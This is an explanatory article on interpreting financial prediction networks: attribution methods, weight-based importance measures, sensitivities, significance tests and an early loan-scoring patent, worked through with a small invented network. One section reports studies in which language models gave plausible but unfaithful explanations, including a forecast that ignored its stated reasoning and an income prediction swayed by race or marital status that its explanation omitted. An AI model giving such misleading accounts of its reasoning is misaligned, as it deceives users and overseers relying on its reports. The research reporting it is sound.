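# Explaining financial prediction networks from their decision boundaries and activations, and the risks of trusting the explanations

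## What is a financial prediction network, and what would it mean to explain one?

A financial prediction network is an artificial neural network that turns numbers about a borrower, a company or a market into a forecast or a decision. Lenders use such networks to estimate whether an applicant will repay, banks use them to flag payments that look fraudulent, and investors use them to forecast prices and volatility. An early example is *Economic prediction using neural networks* (White, 1988), which used them to search for nonlinear regularities in the daily returns of IBM stock. Financial analysts already had simpler formulas, such as Edward Altman's Z-score of 1968, which predicts bankruptcy from a weighted sum of four or five ratios in a company's accounts.

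Anyone who has the formula for a weighted sum can see why a company scored badly. A network lacks this advantage, but people affected by its predictions still want to know the reasons for them. An investor wants to know what a forecast is based on before risking money on it, and US law entitles a declined loan applicant to the principal reasons for the refusal.

### From a weighted sum to a network

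Suppose a lender scores applicants on two inputs, income and debt, and standardises both, so that 0 stands for the average applicant and 1 for one standard deviation above the average. The score is income minus twice debt, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 0. The multipliers, 1 and −2, are the weights, and 0 is the threshold. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1 scores −1, because income adds one point and debt subtracts two, so the lender declines. Each extra unit of debt lowers the score by two points, whatever the applicant's income. On a chart of income against debt, the applicants who score exactly 0 lie on a straight line, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision switches.

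For this reason, *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting* (Arsenault, Wang and Patenaude, 2024) counts a linear model with few inputs as inherently interpretable. It adds that even this formula is a black box to outsiders if the lender publishes the scores but keeps the weights secret.

In a feedforward network, numbers travel one way only, from the inputs through a layer of hidden units to the output. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a curve, commonly tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 and is steep near zero and almost flat beyond about 2 in either direction. The result is the unit's activation. The output is a weighted sum of the activations, and the decision depends on whether it exceeds a threshold. A training algorithm adjusts the weights over many past cases until the outputs come close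 to the known outcomes. No person chooses the weights or decides what a given hidden unit should respond to.

The curve makes a network hard to read because it makes the effect of one input depend on the others. The same change in an input can have a large effect while a unit is on the steep part of the curve, and almost none once the other inputs have pushed the unit onto the flat part. Without the curve, each input would have a fixed effect, and the hidden units would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

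A very small invented network, the example network from here on, is enough to show this. Its inputs are a, a stock's recent return, and b, its trading volume, both standardised. It has two hidden units:

h1 = tanh(2a + b)

h2 = tanh(2a − b)

The output is h1 − h2, and the network predicts "rise" when the output exceeds 1.

| Return a | Volume b | h1 | h2 | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
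| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no rise |
| 0 | 1 | 0.762 | −0.762 | 1.523 | rise |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.964 | 0 | 0.964 | no rise |
| 2 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | no rise |
| 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 | no rise |

When the return is average (a = 0), heavy volume pushes the two units in opposite directions, and the subtraction adds the two pushes together. When the return is high (a = 2), both units are already on the flat top of the curve, so volume hardly moves either of them and their difference almost vanishes. Input a therefore switches the effect of b on and off. A steep fall has the same effect, and at a = −2 and b = 1 the output is again 0.005. The decision boundary is now a curve. At an average return, the network predicts a rise only if volume exceeds about 0.55, and at a volume of 1, only if the return is within about 0.48 of its average.

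### Attributions, for one decision or for the whole model

The most common form of explanation is an attribution, a score for each input that measures how much it contributed to an output. In the loan example, the attributions were +1 for income and −2 for debt. They add up to the applicant's score because they are measured relative to an average applicant, who scores 0. In any linear model, an input's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) starts from this formula.

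The average applicant serves here as the baseline, which supplies a replacement value for any input the method treats as absent. A lender could just as well compare the applicant with someone who only just passed, and the attributions would change even though the score stayed the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main families of methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions about what an input's contribution means. They argue that anyone who reports an attribution should also report those assumptions.

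An attribution of this kind explains one decision, while an explanation of the whole model ranks the inputs over many decisions. Arsenault and colleagues describe a portfolio manager who wants to know why the model made a particular forecast and whether to trust it, and a developer who wants to know which inputs matter across the whole dataset and may then drop some of them. The two explanations differ little for a linear score, since the same weights apply to every decision, but they differ widely in the example network. Over a long run of days with returns near their average, volume would correctly rank as an important input. On a day when a = 2, however, raising volume from 0 to 1 changes the output by only 0.005, so a developer's ranking could be correct and still mislead a manager about that day.

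### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

On a day when a = 0.3 and b = 1, the example network outputs 1.302, so it predicts a rise. Suppose an analyst is told that it does so because the stock has been climbing on heavy volume. Half of this explanation is false, because the above-average return lowered the output. With the same volume and an average return, the output would have been 1.523, and a somewhat stronger return would have cancelled the forecast. The explanation would still seem sensible to the many investors who believe that recent winners go on winning. The analyst could not tell from the wording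 that it was wrong, and would have to run the network again with a different return to find the mistake.

The same thing happens in large systems. Language models, which are far bigger networks trained on text, can write out reasons for their own forecasts, and *TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the forecasts follow those reasons. In one pair of questions, a model called MiniMax-M3 was given the same 30-day price history twice, once with news of an analyst's downgrade and once with news of an upgrade. Its explanations correctly treated the downgrade as bad news and the upgrade as good news, but its forecast was "strong downward" both times. Because the answers came in only four categories, the upgrade may have shifted the model's confidence slightly without changing its answer, but it did not have the effect a reader of the explanation would assume.

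Explanations can also mislead by omitting factors that affected the prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves help people predict their behaviour, but it also reports a bad failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the dominant factor. When the researchers kept the occupation but changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced, the prediction flipped. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Since the researchers changed both at once, we can't tell whether race, marital status or both made the difference, but occupation alone cannot account for the answer.

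Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who relies on a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. An explanation that looks odd at least gives people a reason to check it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people should not grade faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Even if an explanation helps users, that is little evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers.

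Definitions of faithfulness vary. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask that an explanation accurately represent the model's behaviour for a particular input, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg refer to its reasoning. Two models can behave identically but work differently inside. For example, the formula 2 sinh(2b) / (cosh(4a) + cosh(2b)) gives exactly the same output as the example network for every a and b but contains no hidden units. An explanation in terms of a and b would be equally faithful to both, but one in terms of the hidden units h1 and h2 would fit only the network. Behaviour is probably what matters to a lender who has to give reasons, while an engineer who wants to repair a network also needs to know about its inner workings.

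Neither standard is easy to apply to a network of realistic size. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and must rely on proxies that may capture different things. One way around this is to build a network whose workings are known in advance. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses data and a network that are both designed by hand, so there is a true attribution to compare with. The example network is useful for the same reason.

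### Explaining the model and explaining the market

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the model, whether or not the model is right about the market. A faithful explanation of the example network is that it predicts a rise when volume is well above average and the return is close to average. That explanation is worthless as advice about stocks, because nobody fitted the network's weights to prices.

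A trained network is a less extreme case, but the gap remains. Someone who tries enough models on the same price history will find a few that seem to forecast returns by luck, and even a perfect explanation of one of these would describe only a chance pattern in that history. *AttributionLab* notes more generally that a model can be right on every case in a dataset without having learned the process that produced the answers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that two equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same input. Each attribution may be faithful to its own model, but they cannot both be right about what moves the price.

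Chen and colleagues describe the choice as being true to the model or true to the data. They compare two versions of the Shapley value, which is an input's average marginal contribution over all orders of adding the inputs. One version fills in the inputs not yet added without regard to their correlation with the known ones, so it may run the model on combinations that never occur in practice. The other fills in values that usually accompany the known ones. The researchers tested both on a mortality model trained on age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The first version gave no credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, while the second gave it credit because it is correlated with inputs that the model uses.

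Credit of that sort doesn't help a declined borrower. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, whose log odds of default are a linear score, on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by each version and then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the first ranking. This is expected, because in a linear model the first version is the change in the score from setting an input to its average. Still, the result makes clear that the borrower is asking about this particular lender's formula.

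A scientist may well want the opposite. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. The second version recovered more of the 40 because it shared credit among correlated genes, whereas the model had picked one and dropped the others. An investor who hopes to learn from a network what drives returns is in the scientist's position but, unlike in the simulation, nobody knows the true causes. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. It estimates attributions from the data and predictions alone, without querying the model, so at best it can be true to the data. Being true to the data still falls short of explaining the market. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions record associations relative to a chosen reference, and that reading them as causes takes further assumptions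 about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

### Which input matters?

On the earlier day when a = 0 and b = 1, the example network outputs 1.523 and predicts a rise. Which input matters for that prediction?

The forecast depends on heavy volume, because setting b to its average drops the output to 0 and the forecast disappears. It also depends on the return being ordinary, because with a at 2 and the same heavy volume, the output would have been 0.005. On that view, an ordinary return is as necessary to the forecast as heavy volume. Setting the return to its average might suggest that it contributed nothing, but the output stays the same only because the return is already average.

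The word "matters" is ambiguous between these answers, and so is an attribution. Shanklin and colleagues observe that the same list of scores can be used to predict how the output would change if someone altered each input, to rank the inputs, or to pick out a few that count. The size of the change is also important. A sensitivity measures the effect of a slight nudge, which need not resemble the effect of taking an input away. All the weights of this network are known, and anyone can check its output with a pocket calculator, but that does not settle whether the return on that day should get a score of zero or a share of the 1.523.

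## What do weights and sensitivities say about which inputs matter?

Early methods for ranking a network's inputs started from its weights, which can be read directly from the trained network. Some of this work grew out of stock-picking. Yoon and Swales (1991), in *Predicting stock price performance*, compared the predictive power of a neural network with that of discriminant analysis, an older technique that sorts companies into groups by a weighted sum of their characteristics. Swales and Yoon (1992), in *Applying Artificial Neural Networks to Investment Analysis*, reported that a network with nine inputs was significantly better than discriminant analysis at telling strong stocks from weak ones.

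Discriminant analysis kept the advantage of giving each characteristic a coefficient that an analyst can read directly. Yoon, Swales and Margavio (1993), in *A comparison of discriminant analysis versus artificial neural networks*, again found the network better on a set of business data and proposed a method to overcome the network's limitations. Yoon, Guimaraes and Swales (1994), in *Integrating artificial neural networks with rule-based expert systems*, combined a network with a system of written rules so that managers who forecast stock prices would get explanations as well as forecasts. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, credit these two papers with a measure of input importance and compare it with one that David Garson published in 1991.

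### Adding up the paths

An input reaches the output by one path through each hidden unit. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ the weight from that unit to the output. The strength of the path is their product. Yoon's measure adds up the strengths of all the paths that start at an input, then divides by the total size of these sums over all inputs:

Yoon share of input i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ / Σₘ |Σⱼ wₘⱼvⱼ|

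Garson's measure ignores the signs. It takes the size of each unit's output weight, divides it among the inputs in proportion to the size of their weights into that unit, and adds up what each input has received:

Garson share of input i = Σⱼ |vⱼ| (|wᵢⱼ| / Σₘ |wₘⱼ|) / Σⱼ |vⱼ|

Yoon's and Garson's measures rank the inputs of the example network in opposite orders. The network's output is tanh(2a + b) − tanh(2a − b), where a is the stock's return and b is its trading volume. Yoon's measure adds the strengths of each input's two paths. The return's strengths are 2 and −2, which add up to 0, and the volume's are 1 and 1, which add up to 2, so the return gets 0% and volume gets 100%. Garson's measure assigns two thirds of each hidden unit's output weight to the return and one third to volume, so the return gets 67% and volume gets 33%.

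Neither answer describes the network well. The weights along the return's two paths cancel, but their effects on the output cancel only where both units are on equally steep parts of their curves, as they are when a = 0. A return of 2 eliminates the output that heavy volume would otherwise produce, which is hard to reconcile with a share of 0%. Garson's 67% does reflect the return's influence, but it ignores how the paths combine. If the network added its two hidden units instead of subtracting one from the other, volume would have no effect on a day with an average return, because tanh(b) and tanh(−b) cancel. Garson's shares would still be 67% and 33%.

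### Adding the slope of each hidden unit

Mak and Blanning noticed that both measures follow a signal into a hidden unit and out of it but skip the step across the unit itself. How much of a change gets across depends on the slope of the unit's curve, which for tanh is 1 minus the square of the activation. Mak and Blanning average each unit's slope over the training cases and multiply every path by the average slope, sⱼ, of the unit it passes through:

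Mak-Blanning share of input i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼvⱼ / Σₘ |Σⱼ wₘⱼsⱼvⱼ|

This helps when a unit is stuck on the flat part of its curve. Adding a third hidden unit, tanh(4a + 20), to the example network and subtracting 1 from the output leaves the predictions practically unchanged for any return within three standard deviations of the average, because the new unit's activation there is within a millionth of 1. But Yoon's measure now assigns 67% to a and 33% to b, because the path through the new unit has a strength of 4. Mak and Blanning's measure nearly removes that path because the unit's slope is close to zero.

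Even with the correction, the return can still get a 0% share in the original network. This happens if the training days are spread evenly above and below average volume at every level of return, because both hidden units then have the same average slope. If there are instead only two training days, with returns of 0 and 0.5 and a volume of 1 on both, the average slopes are 0.245 and 0.710, and the shares become −49% for the return and 51% for volume. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the days used in the average.

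Mak and Blanning also split each input's contribution by hidden unit, dividing each path by the total size of all the paths. With equal slopes, the return gets +33% through h1 and −33% through h2, while volume gets +17% through each. The split shows that the return acts strongly through both units but in opposite directions, which the total hides. Mak and Blanning write that an input's parts add up to its overall share, but when paths cancel, they add up to only a fraction of it, the same fraction for every input, because the split has a larger denominator. Here the parts for volume add up to 33%, although its overall share is 100%.

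Mak and Blanning tried the method on a decision about whether a firm should launch a new product. Their data were judgments, not financial records, from 36 senior MBA students with an average of four years' work experience. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs and three hidden units. They also fitted a logistic regression (logit) model, a discriminant analysis and a decision tree built with ID3, which chooses the inputs that best separate the two answers.

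| Method | Ranked first | Ranked second |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon | Firm's position in its industry | Cost of market development |
| Mak and Blanning | Firm's position in its industry | Cost of market development |
| Garson | Firm's position in its industry | Firm's financial strength |
| Logit, discriminant analysis, ID3 | Expected growth in demand | Firm's position in its industry |

Mak and Blanning could not explain the disagreement, but they suspected that the network's nonlinearity contributed to it. Models that reproduce the same judgments can rely on different inputs, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. The three network measures agree on which input matters most, but this is not very reassuring because they all start from the same weights.

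Mak and Blanning also split the contributions by hidden unit. The main contributions to one unit came from expected demand growth and a long product life cycle, so they read it as "market attractiveness". A second unit favoured a launch when the firm was dominant in its industry but financially weak, and the third when the firm was financially strong but not dominant. They read these two units as stereotypes of an industry leader short of cash and a rich newcomer. For comparison, they ran a factor analysis, which groups inputs that vary together. Its first factor was similar to the first unit, but the other two looked nothing like the stereotypes. They attributed the difference to factor analysis ignoring the launch decisions. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the stereotypes without independent support, even though a marketing expert would find them convincing.

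### Simulations with a known answer

Researchers have also tested weight measures on invented data, where they know the true ranking of the inputs. A 1997 study of this kind compared a weight-based measure with stepwise selection, the traditional way to choose variables for linear discriminant analysis. The measure identified the significant variables quite well across several network architectures and kinds of data. The study then used data from acquired and liquidated firms as a practical illustration. However, identifying the variables that matter is easier than ranking them, and an analyst who has to name the main reason for a forecast needs the ranking.

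In ecology, *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) later used simulated data with known relationships to compare several methods' rankings of the inputs with the true ranking. The best method summed the path strengths using the raw, signed weights, as in the numerator of Yoon's formula. Its average similarity to the true ranking was 0.92, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's measure, the one ecologists used most, came last.

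Fischer (2015) ran another simulation and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological shortcomings, designed a study to avoid them, and found Garson's measure preferable to the signed weights in every sample he simulated.

The example network suggests one reason such results can differ. If every input pushes the output in only one direction, signed sums capture that effect, and ignoring the signs loses information. But when an input raises the output over part of its range and lowers it over the rest, its signed paths can cancel, while a measure that ignores signs will still detect the input. The formula that performs best in a simulation therefore depends on which relationships the researcher included. An analyst does not know in advance which kind of relationship a trained forecasting network has learned, so neither study establishes which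 formula to use.

Even so, Garson's measure still appears in software and in the literature. R Documentation's *garson* describes a function that computes it for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Interpreting neural network decisions*, a chapter in a book on machine learning in finance, lists both Garson's method and derivative analysis among methods for reliably understanding a network's decisions.

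Every method that reads importance from the weights has a deeper problem. Horel and Giesecke (2019) point out in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* that different sets of weights can produce the same function, and that Garson's measure can differ between them. For instance, we can add two identical hidden units to the example network, both equal to tanh(5b), with output weights of 1 and −1. They cancel exactly, so the output stays the same for every a and b, but Garson's shares change from 67% for the return and 33% for volume to 33% and 67%. Because the two networks behave identically, these two sets of shares cannot both be faithful by the behavioural standard.

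### Nudging one input at a time

A sensitivity avoids this problem because it depends only on how the output responds to the inputs. Klimasauskas's 1991 magazine article *Neural Nets Tell Why* showed programmers how to explain a credit decision this way. The program computes the output twice, once with one input slightly above its original value and once with it the same amount below. The sensitivity is the difference between the two outputs divided by the difference between the two input values.

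Klimasauskas gives the example of an invented applicant who scores 0.3, where any score below 0.5 means refusal. Raising the applicant's income by 10% lifts the score to 0.60, cutting expenses by 10% lifts it to 0.40, and changing "rent" to "own" lifts it only to 0.31. He concludes that low income is the primary reason for the refusal and high expenses a secondary one. He adds that this answer holds only for this applicant, and that an input that has no effect when changed slightly may have a large effect in combination with other values.

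The example network bears him out. Its sensitivities are:

| Return a | Volume b | Output | Sensitivity to a | Sensitivity to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1 | 1.302 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.523 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.302 | −1.41 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.005 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

At a = 0 and b = 1, the sensitivity to the return is 0 and the sensitivity to volume is 0.84, yet moving the return to 2 wipes out the output. The output peaks at a return of 0, so the slope there is zero even though the output falls whichever way the return moves. Klimasauskas suggests making the nudge larger until the output responds. But his program averaged the upward and downward effects, so a larger nudge would not help here. The example network gives the same output for a return of 0.5 as for −0.5, and the difference between the two directions is zero however large the nudge. His suggestion to report each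 direction separately does work, because a move of half a standard deviation either way lowers the output from 1.523 to 0.964.

A sensitivity can show that an explanation is false. The earlier explanation was that the network predicts a rise at a = 0.3 and b = 1 because the stock has been climbing, but the sensitivity to the return there is negative (−1.41), which contradicts it. But at a = 2, both sensitivities are close to zero, even though the high return is why the network does not predict a rise.

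Sensitivities are also hard to compare across inputs, because each is a rate per unit of its input. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its sensitivity by 1,000. Standardising the inputs removes the effect of the choice of unit, but a "unit" of income then depends on how widely incomes vary in the data.

### Pruning a business-cycle forecaster

A researcher can also replace an input instead of nudging it. Utans, Moody and colleagues did this in 1995 with a network that forecast US industrial production twelve months ahead. They had 48 candidate inputs, derived from about ten monthly series such as the Standard & Poor's 500 index and the index of leading indicators, but only 480 months of data, from 1950 to 1989. With so little data, irrelevant inputs could make the forecasts worse.

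For each input, the researchers replaced every value with the input's average and recorded how much the network's error on the training data rose. They called this rise the input's sensitivity. It measures the effect of removing the input without changing the weights, and is not a slope. They then removed inputs one by one, starting with the one whose removal raised the error least.

To decide when to stop removing inputs, the researchers estimated the error on new data by cross-validation, which means leaving out part of the data, retraining on the rest and testing on the part left out. Each retraining started from the network's existing weights, because a random start might have led to different weights and therefore measured a different model. The estimated error reached its first good minimum at 13 inputs, and the error on 120 test months was also lowest there. Dropping the other 35 inputs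 cut the number of weights from 151 to 46 and improved the forecasts.

This is good evidence that most of the 48 inputs were dispensable, although the test was easier than real forecasting. The researchers drew the test months at random from the same 40 years as the training months, so the network could learn from months both before and after the ones it was tested on. Sen and colleagues (2004), in *Improving prediction of neural networks*, later removed the least useful inputs from networks that predict mergers and bankruptcies. They found that adding variables that appear relevant does not necessarily improve prediction.

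A measure of input importance that works for pruning can still mislead as an explanation. In *Neural Network Modelling*, a thread on the SAS forum, pvareschi quotes a SAS course text which warns that redundancy can make such a measure overstate the importance of some inputs, while interactions can make it understate the importance of others. For example, a network might receive two nearly identical interest rates and use five times the first minus four times the second. Replacing either rate with its average would ruin the forecast, so both would look vital, but a network retrained with only one of them would do about as well.

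### Averaging sensitivities over many decisions

Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), from Stanford University and J.P. Morgan, returned to slopes in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*. They computed the sensitivity to each input for every training case, squared it, averaged the squares and took the square root. The results, scaled to add up to 100, rank the inputs for the model as a whole. Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. For the first three days in the table above, the sensitivities to the return average 0, but the root of their average square is 1.15, against 0.95 for volume. The return therefore gets 55% and volume 45%, whereas Yoon's formula gave the return 0%.

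The researchers checked the measure on invented data, generated from this formula plus a little noise:

Y = cos(X1) + sin(X2) + 2X3 + X4 + X5/100

X3 came out about twice as important as X4, the cosine and sine terms were roughly equal, and X5 hardly mattered, as the researchers had hoped. They had chosen a formula in which each input has its own separate term, so that the right ranking would be clear. The test therefore does not cover the difficulty in the example network, where one input switches the effect of another on and off. The researchers list interactions between inputs as future work.

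They then trained a network to predict default from 23 inputs, using 25,000 of 30,000 credit card records. The most important input was the customer's latest repayment status, followed by the latest payment amount and the credit limit. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around each individual prediction, ranked the same three inputs at the top, but it took six hours, compared with half a second for the sensitivities. About ten inputs made up 90% of the total importance. A smaller network that used only those inputs had an average test error of 18.47%, compared with 18.66% for the original. As with the business-cycle forecaster, the ranking was good enough to show which inputs the model didn't need.

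Some of those inputs are categories, such as a customer's marital status, which the network receives as numbers. Horel and colleagues argue that slopes suit them too, because the network treats all its inputs as continuous. It does, but the slope is an odd explanation for a category because it measures the effect of a very small change in the number, which doesn't correspond to any real change in marital status. If the function is curved, that effect may differ a good deal from the effect of changing the category.

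### When is an input significant?

An irrelevant input rarely has a sensitivity of exactly zero, because a network also picks up some noise. Horel and Giesecke therefore designed a test of whether the average squared sensitivity is larger than chance would produce. In a linear model, the true value of this quantity is the square of the input's coefficient, so the test is the counterpart of the t-test in a regression. It requires no retraining, but it is hard to work out how large the statistic would be for an input that has no effect. Horel and Giesecke derived the answer for very large samples and tried two ways of approximating it. One adds up a series of waves and uses deliberately irrelevant inputs to set the scale. The other draws 500 random networks and simulates which of them would rank highest through noise alone.

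They tested both on data with eight inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an outcome that depended on seven of them:

Y = 8 + X1² + X2X3 + cos(X4) + exp(X5X6) + 0.1X7 + noise

Both versions detected all seven relevant inputs in every one of 250 simulated datasets. The wave version also found the irrelevant X8 significant in 35% of the datasets, when the rate should have been 5%. The version with random networks never made this mistake in these datasets, and made it in 0.4% of cases when some of the inputs were correlated. An ordinary t-test in a linear regression reliably detected only X7. It missed X1, for instance, because X1² falls and then rises, so a straight line fitted to it is flat.

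Unlike the earlier simulation, this test included interactions, and the method handled them well. But an input's significance is different from its importance, and inputs can be ranked by importance in more than one way even when the formula is known. X1 ranked first by average squared sensitivity, with 1.31 against 0.48 for X5. Horel and Giesecke also retrained the network without each input in turn and measured how much worse it became. X5 and X6 ranked first on that measure, with 0.130, and X1 scored 0.089. Both rankings are correct, because the first is based on how steeply the outcome responds to an input and the second on how much accuracy the network loses without it.

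Horel and Giesecke then applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, with 68 inputs. All but four inputs were significant at the 5% level. With so much data, even a tiny effect can be significant, so the ranking of the inputs is more informative. The previous sale price ranked first (1.640), followed by land area (1.615) and month of sale (1.340). The floor area of the house ranked only tenth (0.057). The researchers attribute the month's high rank to seasonality, since spring brings the most listings and the best prices. That is plausible, but a large average slope does not show whether the network has learned a spring peak or some other calendar pattern. Floor area may rank low because the inputs include the property's assessed value, which probably reflects its size and so gives the network much of the same information.

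The test's theory assumes that the network grows with the sample until it matches the true relationship, so Horel and Giesecke treat their results as describing the world and not just one network. It also assumes independent observations and a single hidden layer. *Asset Pricing with Neural Networks* (Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin, 2020) extends the test to networks with several layers and applies it to the returns that investors earn for holding risky shares. Only a few of about 800 predictors were significant, and no macroeconomic predictor was significant at the 1% level. The results were consistent across several network architectures. The contrast with house prices is not surprising, because share returns are far less predictable. *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (Mandel and Barnett) also builds on partial derivatives but obtains the reference distribution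 by permutation, and it tests whether a significant input has a linear association with the output.

### Different starts and changing sensitivities

Training begins from random weights, and the starting point affects where it ends. Wildi and Hadji Misheva (2022), in *A Time Series Approach to Explainability for Neural Nets*, demonstrate this with about the simplest network possible, which has one input and one hidden unit. The data follow y = x plus noise. They trained the network three times, using two random starts in a standard program and then a training program of their own:

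| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight into the hidden unit | 5.654 | −4.156 | 1.715 |
| Weight out of the hidden unit | 3.144 | −5.146 | 42.696 |
| Mean squared error | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.890 |

The three networks are almost equally accurate, but the product of the two weights along their only path is about 18, 21 and 73. Wildi and Hadji Misheva conclude that explaining a network by its weights is hardly possible, and that the problem gets worse as networks get deeper. They instead use the output's sensitivity to each input at each point in time. They add an intercept, chosen so that the intercept plus the sum of each input times its sensitivity equals the output exactly, which gives a linear formula for each day.

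For the example network at a = 0.3 and b = 1, the formula is 0.719 − 1.41a + 1.01b. It gives the correct output of 1.302, but more than half of that comes from the intercept, which belongs to neither input. The researchers also derive second derivatives, which measure how quickly a sensitivity changes. These would help at a = 0 and b = 1, where the sensitivity to the return is zero but the second derivative with respect to the return is about −5.1, which clearly indicates the hilltop.

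Sensitivities also depend on the random start, because networks trained from different starts can compute different functions. Wildi and Hadji Misheva trained 100 networks to forecast the next day's Bitcoin return from the previous six daily returns, each with 100 hidden units and 801 weights and thresholds. The networks' sensitivities differed from start to start, and so did the profits from trading on their forecasts. An investor could not have picked the best network from its training results, because the correlation between a network's Sharpe ratio (its return relative to its risk) in the training period and in the later period was −0.138.

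Averaging over the 100 networks gave a much simpler result. The average sensitivity to each of the six past returns was about 0.065 and hardly changed over time, so the average forecast was close to 0.0015 plus 0.065 times the sum of the last six returns. Someone who trades on the average forecast can rely on this formula as a summary of it, but someone who runs only one of the networks can't, because that network's sensitivities may be quite different.

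The small movements that remained in the average sensitivities were similar across all six inputs and most of the networks, so Wildi and Hadji Misheva suspected that they came from the market rather than the random starts. They tried using these movements as a warning signal. On days when the sensitivity to the oldest of the six returns was unusually close to zero relative to the previous 100 days, Bitcoin lost an average of 0.509% the next day, compared with an average daily gain of 0.142% over the whole period. They link weak sensitivity to panic selling and match the last two alerts from a stricter version of the rule to social media messages about Bitcoin in May and June 2021.

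Both stories came after the fact, and the signal did not predict direction very well. Prices still rose after 51.1% of the warning days, compared with 52.2% of all days, so the difference in average returns came from the size of the losses. For the S&P 500, the networks' own forecasts did no better than holding the index. The researchers used a different warning rule there, based on the intercept or on all the sensitivities together, with a lower threshold and a longer window. It kept investors out of the market during some major falls, but it was not a second test of the Bitcoin rule. When the researchers trained networks on the level of the index instead of its daily returns, the sensitivities drifted over time in a way they could not interpret, which they took as a reason to distrust the forecasts.

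## How does distance from the decision boundary explain a decision?

Sensitivities do not reflect the threshold, but a lender's decision changes only when the output crosses it. Another way to explain a decision is therefore to measure how far the case lies from the decision boundary and identify which inputs account for the gap.

### A loan-scoring patent

Curt Levey developed an early method of this kind at HNC, a San Diego company that made neural-network software. He wanted to give networks some abilities of an expert system, a program that reasons from written rules and can cite the rules behind an answer. *Neural network having expert system functionality* (Levey, 1995), US patent 5,398,300, describes the method. The patent was filed in December 1991 and granted in March 1995, but it continues an abandoned application from July 1990. By early 1991 HNC was advertising KnowledgeNet, a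 product that used the method. The European version of the patent, *A neural network with expert system functionality* (Levey, 1992), works through the same loan example.

The loan network has 13 inputs, which cover an applicant's credit history, age, job and home. It has three hidden units and one output between −1 and 1. It was trained on data from past borrowers, with a target of 1 for those who repaid and −1 for those who defaulted. The network approves an applicant if the output exceeds a threshold the user chooses.

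Levey's sample applicant was 40 years old and had lived at the same address for 23 years, but had been in the credit agency's files for only 25 months. The applicant had one active account and no record of late payment. The inputs for number of store cards and time in the present job were missing. The network approved the loan, and the applicant repaid it.

Levey measures the strength of a decision by its "Decisiveness", the distance from the output to the threshold as a percentage of the largest distance possible on that side:

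Decisiveness of an approval = 100% × (S − T) / (U − T)

Decisiveness of a refusal = 100% × (T − S) / (T − L)

Here S is the output, T is the threshold, and U and L are the highest and lowest values the output can take. The sample applicant's Decisiveness was 13.4%. For example, an output of 0.134 with a threshold of 0 would give this figure. The approval was weak but not unusual, since most cases in the test data scored below 40%.

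### Comparing the applicant with the average

Levey's "Decision Explanation" takes the known inputs one at a time, treats each as unknown and records how far the output moves. The program gives an unknown input a default value, typically its mean. For an approval, the formula is:

Contribution of input i = output with the actual value − output with the default value

For a refusal, the program reverses the subtraction, so a positive contribution always supports the decision. The program then rescales the contributions so that the largest has a size of 100.

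Rerunning the whole network for each input would use 42 weights, 39 into the three hidden units and three from them to the output. Levey's shortcut keeps the weighted sum that each hidden unit has already computed. If an input changes from v to v′, each sum changes by v′ − v times the weight from that input to the unit. The program therefore needs only six weights, the three that leave the input and the three that reach the output. The result is the same as from a full run, and the calculation should be about seven times as fast, since Levey says computing time is roughly proportional to the number of weights.

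### Allowing for missing information

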